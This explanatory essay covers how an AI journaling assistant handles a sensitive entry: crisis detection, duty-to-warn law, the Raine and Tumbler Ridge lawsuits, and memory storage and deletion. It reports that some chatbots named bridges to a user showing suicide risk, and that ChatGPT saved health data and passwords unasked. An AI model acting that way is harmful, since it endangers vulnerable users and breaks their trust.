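| "No wonder you can't tell Sam about the antidepressant." | "And Sam doesn't know you've stopped the antidepressant." | "Can't" makes the secret Sam's fault. The open reply leaves the reason to the writer. |
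| "A caring partner would have noticed that something was wrong." | "I only know the little you've written, so I can't say what went wrong between you." | Sam fails a test without knowing about it. The open reply presents the gap as a limit on the assistant, not a flaw in the writer's story. |
| "Take some space and put yourself first for a while." | "If you'd like to write more, what has stayed with you from it?" | The advice assumes that Sam is the problem. The question allows an answer about anger, guilt or fear. |

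Siding against Sam would probably comfort the writer more at the time, but it would make their next conversation with Sam harder, because the writer would believe an outsider had confirmed their version. The open reply assumes that the night was painful, but the writer can easily correct that.

If the writer pushes back with something like "So you think this is my fault?", the assistant could answer, "No. I don't know enough to blame either of you, and you can be hurt without my deciding who's at fault." It should not give in and blame Sam, or start listing what the writer might have done wrong.

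The writer also needs advice about stopping an antidepressant safely, which neither reply in the table includes. That advice mentions irritability, so right after a fight it could sound as if the assistant were taking Sam's side. The assistant should present it as information about the drug and not suggest that withdrawal caused the quarrel, because it doesn't know whether that's true.

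## What should the assistant do when an entry suggests danger?

The writer of the sample entry has just stopped an antidepressant. The entry doesn't mention suicide or violence, but US antidepressant labels carry a warning for doctors and families to watch for suicidal thoughts when the dose changes, including when it is lowered. The assistant could add a sentence to its medication advice, much as a pharmacist probably would: "If your mood drops sharply or you start thinking about hurting yourself, get help the same day." A crisis number would be too much for someone who has reported only a fight and a night in the spare room.

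One more sentence from the writer could change that.

| Kind of entry | What the writer might add | What the reply should do |
|---|---|---|
| Past despair | "I felt suicidal the winter before I met Sam." | Respond to the memory and ask whether any of that feeling has come back |
| Passing dark thought | "For a minute last night I wished I wouldn't wake up." | Ask directly about suicide, mention a helpline and keep talking |
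| Current risk to the writer | "I've decided to end my life tonight." | Urge the writer to contact emergency or crisis services now, and drop every other subject |
| Threat to someone else | "I'm going to hurt Sam when they get home." | Urge the writer to leave before Sam arrives and call for help; refuse anything that would help them do it |

Clinicians judge whether a statement signals danger by asking whether the person intends to act, how, when, and whether they have the means. An assistant can rarely work this out from the wording alone. Someone who writes about a bad winter years ago may be hinting that they are struggling again this winter, while "I could kill Sam" usually expresses ordinary annoyance.

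So the assistant has to ask about suicide. A 2014 review of 13 studies by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked, although many people worry that the question will plant the idea. The question should be plain, such as "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" Asking "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" encourages the writer to say no. The assistant shouldn't keep asking whether the writer will tell Sam about the tablets, but if the writer avoids a question about suicide, the assistant should ask again.

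If the answer is no, the assistant can accept it and return to what the writer came to say. If the answer is yes and the writer may act soon, the reply should be short. For someone in the United States, it might read:

> "Please call or text 988 now, or call 911 if you might act on this in the next few minutes. Is there someone you feel safe with who could stay with you tonight? If there's anything nearby you might use to hurt yourself, move away from it."

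This reply says "someone you feel safe with" because the assistant doesn't know whether Sam is that person.

### Signs that are easy to miss

Models have handled explicit statements fairly well for some time. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions. For intermediate-risk questions, how often they answered directly didn't follow the clinicians' ratings.

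Indirect signs of danger are harder to handle. In another 2025 study, Jared Moore and colleagues posed as a user who had just lost a job and asked chatbots about tall bridges in New York. Some of the chatbots, including ones sold for therapy, named bridges.

A journal makes this even harder because the signs may be weeks apart and innocent by themselves. The writer might mention the antidepressant in one entry, describe giving away a guitar in another, and later ask what happens to a joint bank account when one holder dies.

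In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within one long conversation, they improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

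These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The company also wrote the tests and decided which responses were safe. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note that wrongly records a suicide plan could affect how ChatGPT treats someone for as long as the note lasts.

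In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to over 98% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, responded appropriately in 56% of the longer conversations. Newer models have replaced both, but Opus 4.5's lower rate in longer conversations is another reason to test whole conversations.

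### When memory is off

Safety summaries are also why OpenAI can use some earlier context in high-risk situations, even when memory is off or the chat is temporary.

OpenAI says the notes are narrow in scope, last for a limited time and are used only for serious safety concerns. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the sample entry shouldn't produce one, though "I wished I wouldn't wake up" might. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how long the notes last or whether users can read and correct them.

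The exception is defensible because someone who turns off memory to keep a diagnosis out of a cover letter probably isn't asking the assistant to ignore last night's suicide plan. But many people will assume that "off" has no exceptions, and someone who learns of this one only after a crisis may feel deceived. OpenAI could avoid this by stating the exception beside the memory switch as well as on a help page, and by showing people their own notes once the danger has passed.

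### What the law asks of therapists

Telling another person about an entry is a much bigger step than summarizing it, because a summary stays inside the service. For fifty years, therapists have had to decide under legal pressure whether to take that step.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning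 the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, depending on the case. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

Later law narrowed the *Tarasoff* duty. In 1978 a California appeal court declined to extend it to a patient's suicide, so therapists there don't have to warn the family, though they must still treat the patient competently. In 1980 the California Supreme Court refused to require warnings about threats against no specific person. A 1985 statute then limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. It protects therapists who make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Some other states require a warning, and some only permit one. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the duty altogether in 1999.

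An entry that says "I'm going to hurt Sam when they get home" would plainly create a duty to warn Sam if a patient said it to a therapist in California, because it names a victim and a time. The suicidal entries would not create that duty, however worried the therapist was.

It is unsettled whether an AI company owes anyone a similar duty. A company doesn't examine its users or plan their treatment, which weakens the comparison with a therapist. But it can search millions of conversations for signs of danger, which no therapist can do, and decide how to respond.

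### Who finds out

The main responses differ in how many people learn about the entry. The table follows OpenAI's system, which has the most public detail.

| Response | Who else learns of it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline shown in the chat | No one | Nothing |
| Switch to another model | No one | Nothing |
| Human review | A small team of trained reviewers | Enough of the situation to judge how serious it is |
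| Trusted Contact alert | One adult the user has chosen | That self-harm came up in a worrying way |
| Parent alert | The parent of a teenager with a linked account | What the parent needs to protect the teenager |
| Police referral | Police | Details of the account and the suspected threat |

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would begin sending some conversations that show acute distress to its slower reasoning models, whichever model the user had picked. In Claude's consumer app, a small classifier model checks for signs of suicide risk and can bring up a banner with local helplines.

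OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the alert for adults. The user nominates one person, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message that doesn't quote the chat.

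This is a good design because the user consents in advance, chooses who is alerted and gets a warning first. Its weakness is that the user may not update the contact when the relationship changes. The writer of the sample entry may well have nominated Sam a year ago. An alert wouldn't mention the antidepressant, but it would send Sam to the spare room with questions the writer isn't ready to answer, and if the writer is afraid of Sam, it could make things worse. When ChatGPT warns the user, it could let them choose a different contact.

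Teenagers have less say over who is told. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that parents can't normally see a teenager's conversations, but that the company may notify them if its system and reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm. The company may also share information with emergency responders. For adults, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because the conversations are so private. Its police referrals concern threats to others.

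### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* argues that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and that the company was negligent.

The family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. If those numbers are right, OpenAI would have had 23 occasions to act even if it had responded only to flags above 90% confidence. The family also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them for human review, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported.

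OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in its answer to the court that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

Both accounts could be accurate. If ChatGPT did direct the user to help 100 times, the hundredth time was probably no more useful than the tenth, and a response other than another phone number was needed well before then.

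No court has ruled on who is right. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the case with 12 others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central issue is whether ChatGPT is a product, which the families argue so that the stricter rules for defective products apply, or a service, as OpenAI says. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to the law-journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), so the families may lose that point. Their negligence claims don't depend on it in the same way.

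### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the dead were children. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account and that human reviewers had then examined it. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's test for going to the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

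How close OpenAI came to calling the police is less certain. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but leadership decided against it. Edelson is the law firm that represents the Raines and is relying on press reports.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its test for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer has to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. The new test goes further than California's rule for therapists, who aren't liable for failing to warn unless a patient has threatened an identifiable victim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told the town he is "deeply sorry" that the company didn't alert the police.

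An apology isn't a legal finding, and survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California, alleging negligence. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims in September. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company has asked the court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. OpenAI is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over records, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

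In the latest ruling, on 3 December, the judge ordered most of the chat logs to be released five days later but didn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the judge as calling ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". The suits are therefore partly about ChatGPT's replies, which a call to the police would not have corrected.

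### What the law asks of chatbots

Legislators have so far regulated how a chatbot replies to the user more than whether it alerts someone else. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated interactions. That probably includes many AI journals and may include general assistants, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

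An operator must maintain and publish a protocol that stops its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has similarly required operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025.

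Both laws apply to whoever offers the chatbot, so the maker of a small journaling app can't leave compliance to the company that supplies its model. Neither requires the operator to tell the user's family or the police.

California's yearly count of crisis referrals will be a poor measure of safety. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed the boy in the Raine case to help more than 100 times, which would have added more than 100 referrals to the count. A regulator would learn more from how often conversations became safer after a referral.

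### Missed danger and false alarms

Missing a suicide plan can lead to a death, but setting every threshold as low as possible would flag many users who aren't in danger, because very few are at any one time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

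In a group of 100,000 users, that would be 150 people. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 143 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only one alert in eight would be right.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Showing a helpline to 1,000 people who don't need it will mildly annoy most of them, but sending police to 1,000 homes will humiliate some people in front of their families and may get a few hurt. Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI defended its old threshold in a similar way, saying it avoided over-enforcement because a police visit can be distressing. That reasoning holds for most of the people a detector flags, who include novelists and angry teenagers, though it seems feeble after Tumbler Ridge.

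False alarms can also make people who never set one off less willing to confide. In 1997, Carol Ford and colleagues played high-school students recordings of a doctor's visit. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to discuss sensitive subjects, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states in 2014 and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped mentioning violent thoughts or therapists stopped asking. Comparisons between states can't establish that the laws were the cause, but the possibility is serious. The risk of discouraging disclosure may be greater for an assistant, since some people confide in one precisely because they think no human is listening.

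The assistant should therefore need very little evidence to act within the conversation, such as by asking a direct question, and much more to alert anyone outside it. A Trusted Contact alert should require human review, and a call to the police should require a specific reason to think that someone's life is in imminent danger. An AI journal should explain these rules before the user writes the first entry. Some people will write less as a result, but they would stop altogether if they first learned of the rules when the police contacted them.

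The assistant will still sometimes ask about suicide when the writer was only being dramatic. The writer might answer, "God, no. I can't say anything in here." The assistant could reply, "Thanks for telling me. I asked because you wrote that you wished you wouldn't wake up, and I didn't want to guess what you meant. You were writing about the fight with Sam."

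## What should the assistant store, and for how long?

After a night like the one in the sample entry, a company's servers can hold the entry, the assistant's replies, perhaps an answer to a question about suicide, and any notes the system made from them. The notes matter most for later conversations. Two audits of ChatGPT accounts give some idea of what such notes contain.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

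The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this right to study ChatGPT's saved memories. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their ChatGPT records and donated them to the study. The records contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people.

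Users had apparently asked ChatGPT to save very few of these memories. The researchers searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", and found such a phrase in only 4% of cases. The search was crude, because the trigger phrases listed in the paper are all English, while nearly half of the people with memories mostly wrote in other languages. But it would have to have missed hundreds of requests to change this conclusion.

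The researchers used GPT-4o to check the memories for personal data and "special-category" data, as the GDPR defines them. Special-category data covers subjects such as health, religion and sexuality. They also used it to identify psychological content, meaning any reference to what the person wants, intends, feels, believes or knows.

| Content | Share of memories | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
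| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data | 7% | 54% |
| Health information | About 4% | 35% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% of those with memories |

Health notes made up a small share of all notes but appeared in more than a third of accounts. A typical account might hold thirty routine notes and one about an illness.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 English-language memories by hand to check the model. They agreed with each other on the GDPR categories 88% of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time, so the figures for personal and health data are rough. The rates for psychological content were 96% and 93%, so the 52% figure is more reliable. But the psychological memories are less intimate than that label suggests. Nearly three-quarters recorded a wish or preference, which can be as mild as wanting a better work-life balance. Only 14% recorded an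 emotion, such as the memory that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

Most of the memories were accurate. GPT-4o judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased something the user had written, and that another 14% followed logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, sometimes because the user had uploaded a file that the model couldn't see. In other cases ChatGPT had guessed, as when someone asked for "bands like Nirvana" and it saved that they like Nirvana. A wrong guess about an illness might do more harm than one about music.

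In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 users. About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, and only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember them. Garimella doesn't report how often GPT-5's labels agreed with those of human coders, and warns that some results may be wrong.

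Garimella counted only 23 memories that amounted to medical records, but these were far more revealing. One listed six drugs with their doses, including an antidepressant. That is far fewer records than the health figures from Dash and colleagues would suggest, probably because Garimella counted only clinical detail, while Dash and colleagues counted any mention of health.

The amount of information about other people in the memories was more surprising. More than one user in four had at least one memory with identifying information about someone else, such as a child's name and age, a spouse's employer or an ex-partner's behaviour. Garimella points out that these people never agreed to have this information stored and can't ask for its deletion. In Europe they have legal rights over their data, but those rights are of little use to Sam, who doesn't know that a note exists.

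### OpenAI's promise about health details

OpenAI announced the memory feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), where it said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had also designed memory to refuse to save data such as passwords. The promise about sensitive information was still on OpenAI's help pages when Dash and colleagues took a screenshot on 23 January 2026.

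By October 2026, OpenAI no longer made this promise. It now says on its memory page that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it, and recommends a non-personalised temporary chat to anyone who wants to avoid this.

The audits suggest that the old promise never described the product well. In one, ChatGPT had stored health information on a third of the participants, although users had rarely asked it to save anything. In the other, Garimella found a student's database password and an access token for an analytics account, both saved word for word. The new wording is more accurate, but it also replaces a limit on the company with a warning to the user.

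OpenAI doesn't explain the change on the page, but one likely reason is that health memories can be useful. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* gives an example from Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on personalisation. A nurse had recommended four vaccinations for a trip. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. This is a favourable anecdote from someone responsible for the feature, but the benefit is real, and a service that stores no health information can't provide it.

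Both audits examined individual saved memories, and much of their data probably predates the summary that ChatGPT now keeps in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current system in June 2026, describes saved memories as relying on "strong cues" such as an instruction to remember something. That description is hard to reconcile with an audit in which 96% of memories had no detected request. The company says the new system more easily picks up things people mention in passing, so sensitive details probably haven't become rarer, although the audits can't confirm this.

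### What remains after deletion

The table lists the main choices for a writer who regrets the entry the next morning and wants ChatGPT to forget it. It is based on the memory page and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| What the writer does | Effect | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | The entry and replies disappear from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Any saved memory made from the chat |
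| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using the note | The chat, and possibly a log of the note for up to 30 days |
| Deletes the line in the memory summary | The line disappears | The chat it came from, and any saved memory |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the subject less | Everything |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops personalising its replies | All past chats, which can produce new memories if the writer turns memory back on |

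Each of the first three actions removes one copy but leaves another that ChatGPT may still be able to use. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the original chat. Because that may not be enough, OpenAI also advises removing the information from any other chats, files and connected apps where it appears. The 30-day limit has exceptions, such as when the company has a legal duty to keep the data.

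"Don't mention this again" is the most misleading option. If ChatGPT stops bringing up the antidepressant, the writer can reasonably assume that the information has been deleted, when it is still stored. A label such as "Hide this but keep it" would be clearer.

Deleting a chat can also remove more than the user wants to. ChatGPT users can delete a whole conversation but not a single message, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a computer-science paper about erasing assistants' memories. Someone who keeps a year of journal entries in one long chat would have to delete the whole year to remove 21 words. Deleting a single message wouldn't always remove the information either, because later replies may depend on it. In the paper's example, two messages gave a user's location, and a reader could still work it out from later messages after those two were deleted.

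Memory systems make new notes from old ones. A detail from one entry can pass into a summary, and then into the next summary, without any record of where it came from. In a test for *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model produced 967 memories from 2,795 messages. The paper also reports that one version of mem0, a widely used memory tool, copied the text of each deleted memory into a history table.

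In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured what such leftovers reveal. They gave a small language model an invented secret code, had the system build a summary that included it, and then deleted the original message. When they asked for the code directly, the model gave it in about two-thirds of cases. A model that had never received the code never produced it.

They also found that if the system recorded which messages each summary came from, it could discard the affected summaries after a deletion and rebuild them from what was left. This made the code unrecoverable in the settings they tested. Those settings were simple, since each summary was only the stored messages joined together, and the record of sources was complete. Real summaries blend and rephrase messages, which makes their sources harder to track. Still, a company that keeps this record can make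 one "forget this" button apply to every note made from an entry. Without the record, a request to forget may change only what the system looks up, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains.

Deleting an entry and all the notes derived from it can still leave clues elsewhere. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long fictional conversations, along with ordinary messages that implied each secret only when combined. They then deleted the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it. Language models could still infer the secret from the remaining clues in 85% to 99% of cases. After the researchers deleted ten more messages chosen by a model, the rate was still between 39% and 76%.

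For the sample entry, the clues might be a cancelled pharmacy reminder, a question about dizziness and a search for a new doctor. The trails of clues in *MemCut* were deliberate, so the study doesn't measure how often real secrets would survive deletion. A company can promise to delete an entry and every note made from it, but the study shows that it can't guarantee the assistant will never guess what the entry said.

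### Ways to store less

Deletion is unreliable, so it's better not to create an unwanted note at all. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people about times they had told an AI something and later wanted it to forget, then sorted the 179 incidents into 15 kinds of information. The sample entry contains at least two of these, health information and details of an intimate relationship, and might also count as an "emotionally vulnerable disclosure". Some participants had written while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. The study recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it can't show how common that is.

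Services have several ways to limit what they remember. Each has a cost.

| Option | What happens to the sample entry | What the writer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first | The system proposes a note and saves it only if the writer agrees | An uninterrupted conversation |
| Separate stores | Only the journal can search the entry | Better answers elsewhere, for example about sleep |
| Temporary chat | The system makes no memory, and the chat stays out of the history | The ability to reread the entry |
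| Expiry date | The system deletes its note after a set time | A view of long-term patterns, such as a third lapse in a year |
| Storage on the device | The entry stays on the writer's phone or computer | Easy backup and access from elsewhere |

The users Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to give consent when a system creates a memory. Asking at that moment is the most direct way to respect their wishes, but people will soon click "yes" without reading if the question appears after every message. A journal could instead hold its proposed notes until the writer next opens it, show them in full, and discard any the writer ignores.

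Separate memory stores require no decision when something is written. ChatGPT offers something similar with project-only memory, which lets chats in a project draw on each other but keeps them from sharing memory with chats outside it. The drawback is repetition. In 2024, when OpenAI planned to give each GPT (a version of ChatGPT customised for one purpose) its own memory, it warned users that they might need to repeat details they had already shared. Few people would mind mentioning their marriage twice, but repeating an allergy is a nuisance, and forgetting to repeat it could be dangerous.

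Temporary chats are more private but poorly suited to a diary, because the writer has to choose between rereading an entry later and keeping it out of memory. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can't reopen a temporary chat unless they save it, which turns it into a regular chat that can add to memory. They must also decide before the first message whether the chat can draw on existing memories. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

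Xu and colleagues designed a tool called FENCE to avoid that choice. Users select the kinds of information they want to protect, with all 15 selected at the start. When FENCE detects one of them, it keeps the whole conversation out of memory, even if the user doesn't ask. By default, it deletes the conversation after 24 hours. The user can extend this to a week, or switch the conversation to a "protected" state that keeps it in the history but out of memory. An AI journal should use the protected state as its default, because a diary needs to keep its entries.

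Fifteen people tried FENCE in sessions of about an hour, using fictional scenarios based on their own experiences. They found it more usable and trustworthy than cleaning up memories afterwards. The study doesn't show whether people would still like it after a month of use, if it had hidden things they wanted the assistant to remember. Because FENCE acts on whole conversations, a nut allergy mentioned in the same chat as a fight with Sam would stay out of memory too.

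Expiry dates address a different weakness. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, even when they are no longer true. A person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, complained about one that kept an old impression: "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." The Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on its memories and got one with a wedding ring, although the marriage had ended. An expiry date would remove such a note even if the system never detected the error.

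Even if a journal is stored on the writer's own device, a hosted model has to receive the text in order to reply. FENCE, for example, checked for sensitive content with a model on the local machine, then sent the conversation to Google's Gemini for an answer. Installed apps can also store data remotely, as ChatGPT's Mac app does when it sends uploaded files to OpenAI's cloud. A fully local journal needs a model small enough to run on the device, and the model's replies will usually be worse. Keeping everything local also protects the writer more from the company than from Sam, who may know the laptop's password.

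Dash and colleagues tried removing the person from the question instead. Their tool rewrites "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a general question about strategies for quitting. In a small test, the rewritten questions revealed less about the user and mostly got equally useful answers. This approach would suit someone asking how to stop an antidepressant safely. It can't help with a journal entry, because removing the writer would defeat the entry's purpose.

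### What to keep from the sample entry

The entry and any notes about it need different rules. An AI journal should keep the entry until the writer deletes it, because people keep diaries partly to reread them. The assistant's interpretations, such as a remark that Sam sounds controlling, should never become notes. By default, the system should add nothing from the entry to the memory that other conversations can use, and it should propose at most one note.

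| Fact in the entry | Should it become a note? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| The writer stopped an antidepressant | Yes, if the writer agrees | Three months |
| Sam doesn't know | No, but the note about the antidepressant should be marked private | As long as that note lasts |
| They fought again | No | Only in the journal |
| The writer slept in the spare room | No | Only in the journal |

The antidepressant is the only fact here with a clear use elsewhere, for example in an answer about sleep or a new prescription. If the writer typed the entry on 5 May, the proposed note might read:

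> "5 May: 'I stopped taking my antidepressant last week.' May have changed since. Private: leave out of anything other people will read."

The note quotes the writer because a paraphrase can introduce errors and judgments. "Struggles with depression" adds a diagnosis, and "doesn't take medication as prescribed" adds a criticism that may be false if a doctor approved the change. The date matters too, because someone who reads the note later can't otherwise tell when "last week" was.

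Notes about temperament carry another risk. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference such as "Gets anxious and overwhelmed by detailed health or money information" can lead a model to leave out facts the person needs without saying so. For example, a system that recorded the writer as easily upset by medical advice might later omit a warning about withdrawal.

The three-month limit is a judgment rather than a research finding. Withdrawal symptoms often pass within a few weeks but last much longer for some people. The writer asks about bad sleep just over a month after the entry, so a note with a 30-day limit would expire shortly before it became useful. By August, the assistant could tell little from the note about whether the writer was taking the tablets. If the writer declines the note, the assistant can still ask about recent medication changes when the writer asks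 about sleep.

The secret is harder to handle. A separate note saying that the writer is hiding something from Sam would be embarrassing if Sam saw the memory page, and it could be out of date by the next day if the writer told Sam. But if the assistant didn't know that the antidepressant was private, it might mention it in a holiday packing list that the writer was about to share. Marking the note about the antidepressant as private guards against this without naming Sam.

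The fight and the spare room belong only in the journal. One quarrel, even with the word "again", is too little evidence for a note such as "has frequent conflicts at home", which would affect later conversations long after the couple had made up. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* similarly objected when companions treated single experiences as fixed traits. If the writer later wants to know how often these fights happen, the journal can search its entries and count the fights, and the writer can check the answer.

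A ban on notes about other people would go too far. One of OpenAI's first examples of a useful memory was that a user's toddler loves jellyfish, which helped with a birthday card. A reasonable test is whether the note helps the user do something for the other person. A note about someone's nut allergy would pass, but a note about how they behaved in a fight would not, and they would have no chance to correct it.

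## When should the assistant bring up what it remembers?

Suppose the writer of the sample entry has approved a note saying that they stopped an antidepressant. A month later, they ask the assistant for help with a cover letter, and a few days after that, they ask why they are sleeping badly. The note may still be true both times, but the assistant should bring it up only when answering the question about sleep.

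### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. Under this theory, information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's landlord.

The theory describes each flow by five elements: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "only for treatment". A change in any of the five elements can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

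| Element | Original entry | Note used in the cover letter | Note used in the sleep answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The writer | The writer | The writer |
| Sender | The writer | The assistant, in the writer's name | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant and its company | An employer | The writer |
| Type | Health | Health | Health |
| Terms | In confidence, for reflection | In a document strangers may keep | In confidence, for advice |

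In the cover letter, both the recipient and the terms change, so the letter shouldn't mention the antidepressant or even hint at it with a line about regaining energy after a difficult spring. In the sleep answer, the fact goes back to the person who supplied it, for a closely related purpose. The main risk is that Sam might be looking at the screen and become a recipient without the assistant knowing.

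A memory being on the same subject isn't quite enough reason to bring it up. A move to the spare room could also explain bad sleep, but the writer mentioned it as part of a fight. Someone who only wanted to sleep would not welcome an answer that began with the fight.

### What people want from an assistant that remembers

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) uses contextual integrity to interpret interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States. All of them regularly used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or had before cutting back. Seven welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or other facts about their bodies, because they were tired of explaining them. For someone who types slowly, not having to repeat things makes the assistant more accessible as well as more convenient.

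But Taheri and colleagues also describe three ways the information turned up where people hadn't put it. In over-anchoring, the assistant applies one stored fact to everything. One participant had mentioned that caregivers help in the morning, and afterwards every suggestion to drink water in the evening came with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. In misattribution, the assistant assigns someone else's details to the user. One participant did research for a client, and the assistant listed the client's workplaces as the participant's own. In bleed, information crosses a boundary the user has set up. One participant kept a separate nutrition persona in Gemini, but when they asked an ordinary question about dinner with a friend, Gemini said the restaurant didn't suit their diet.

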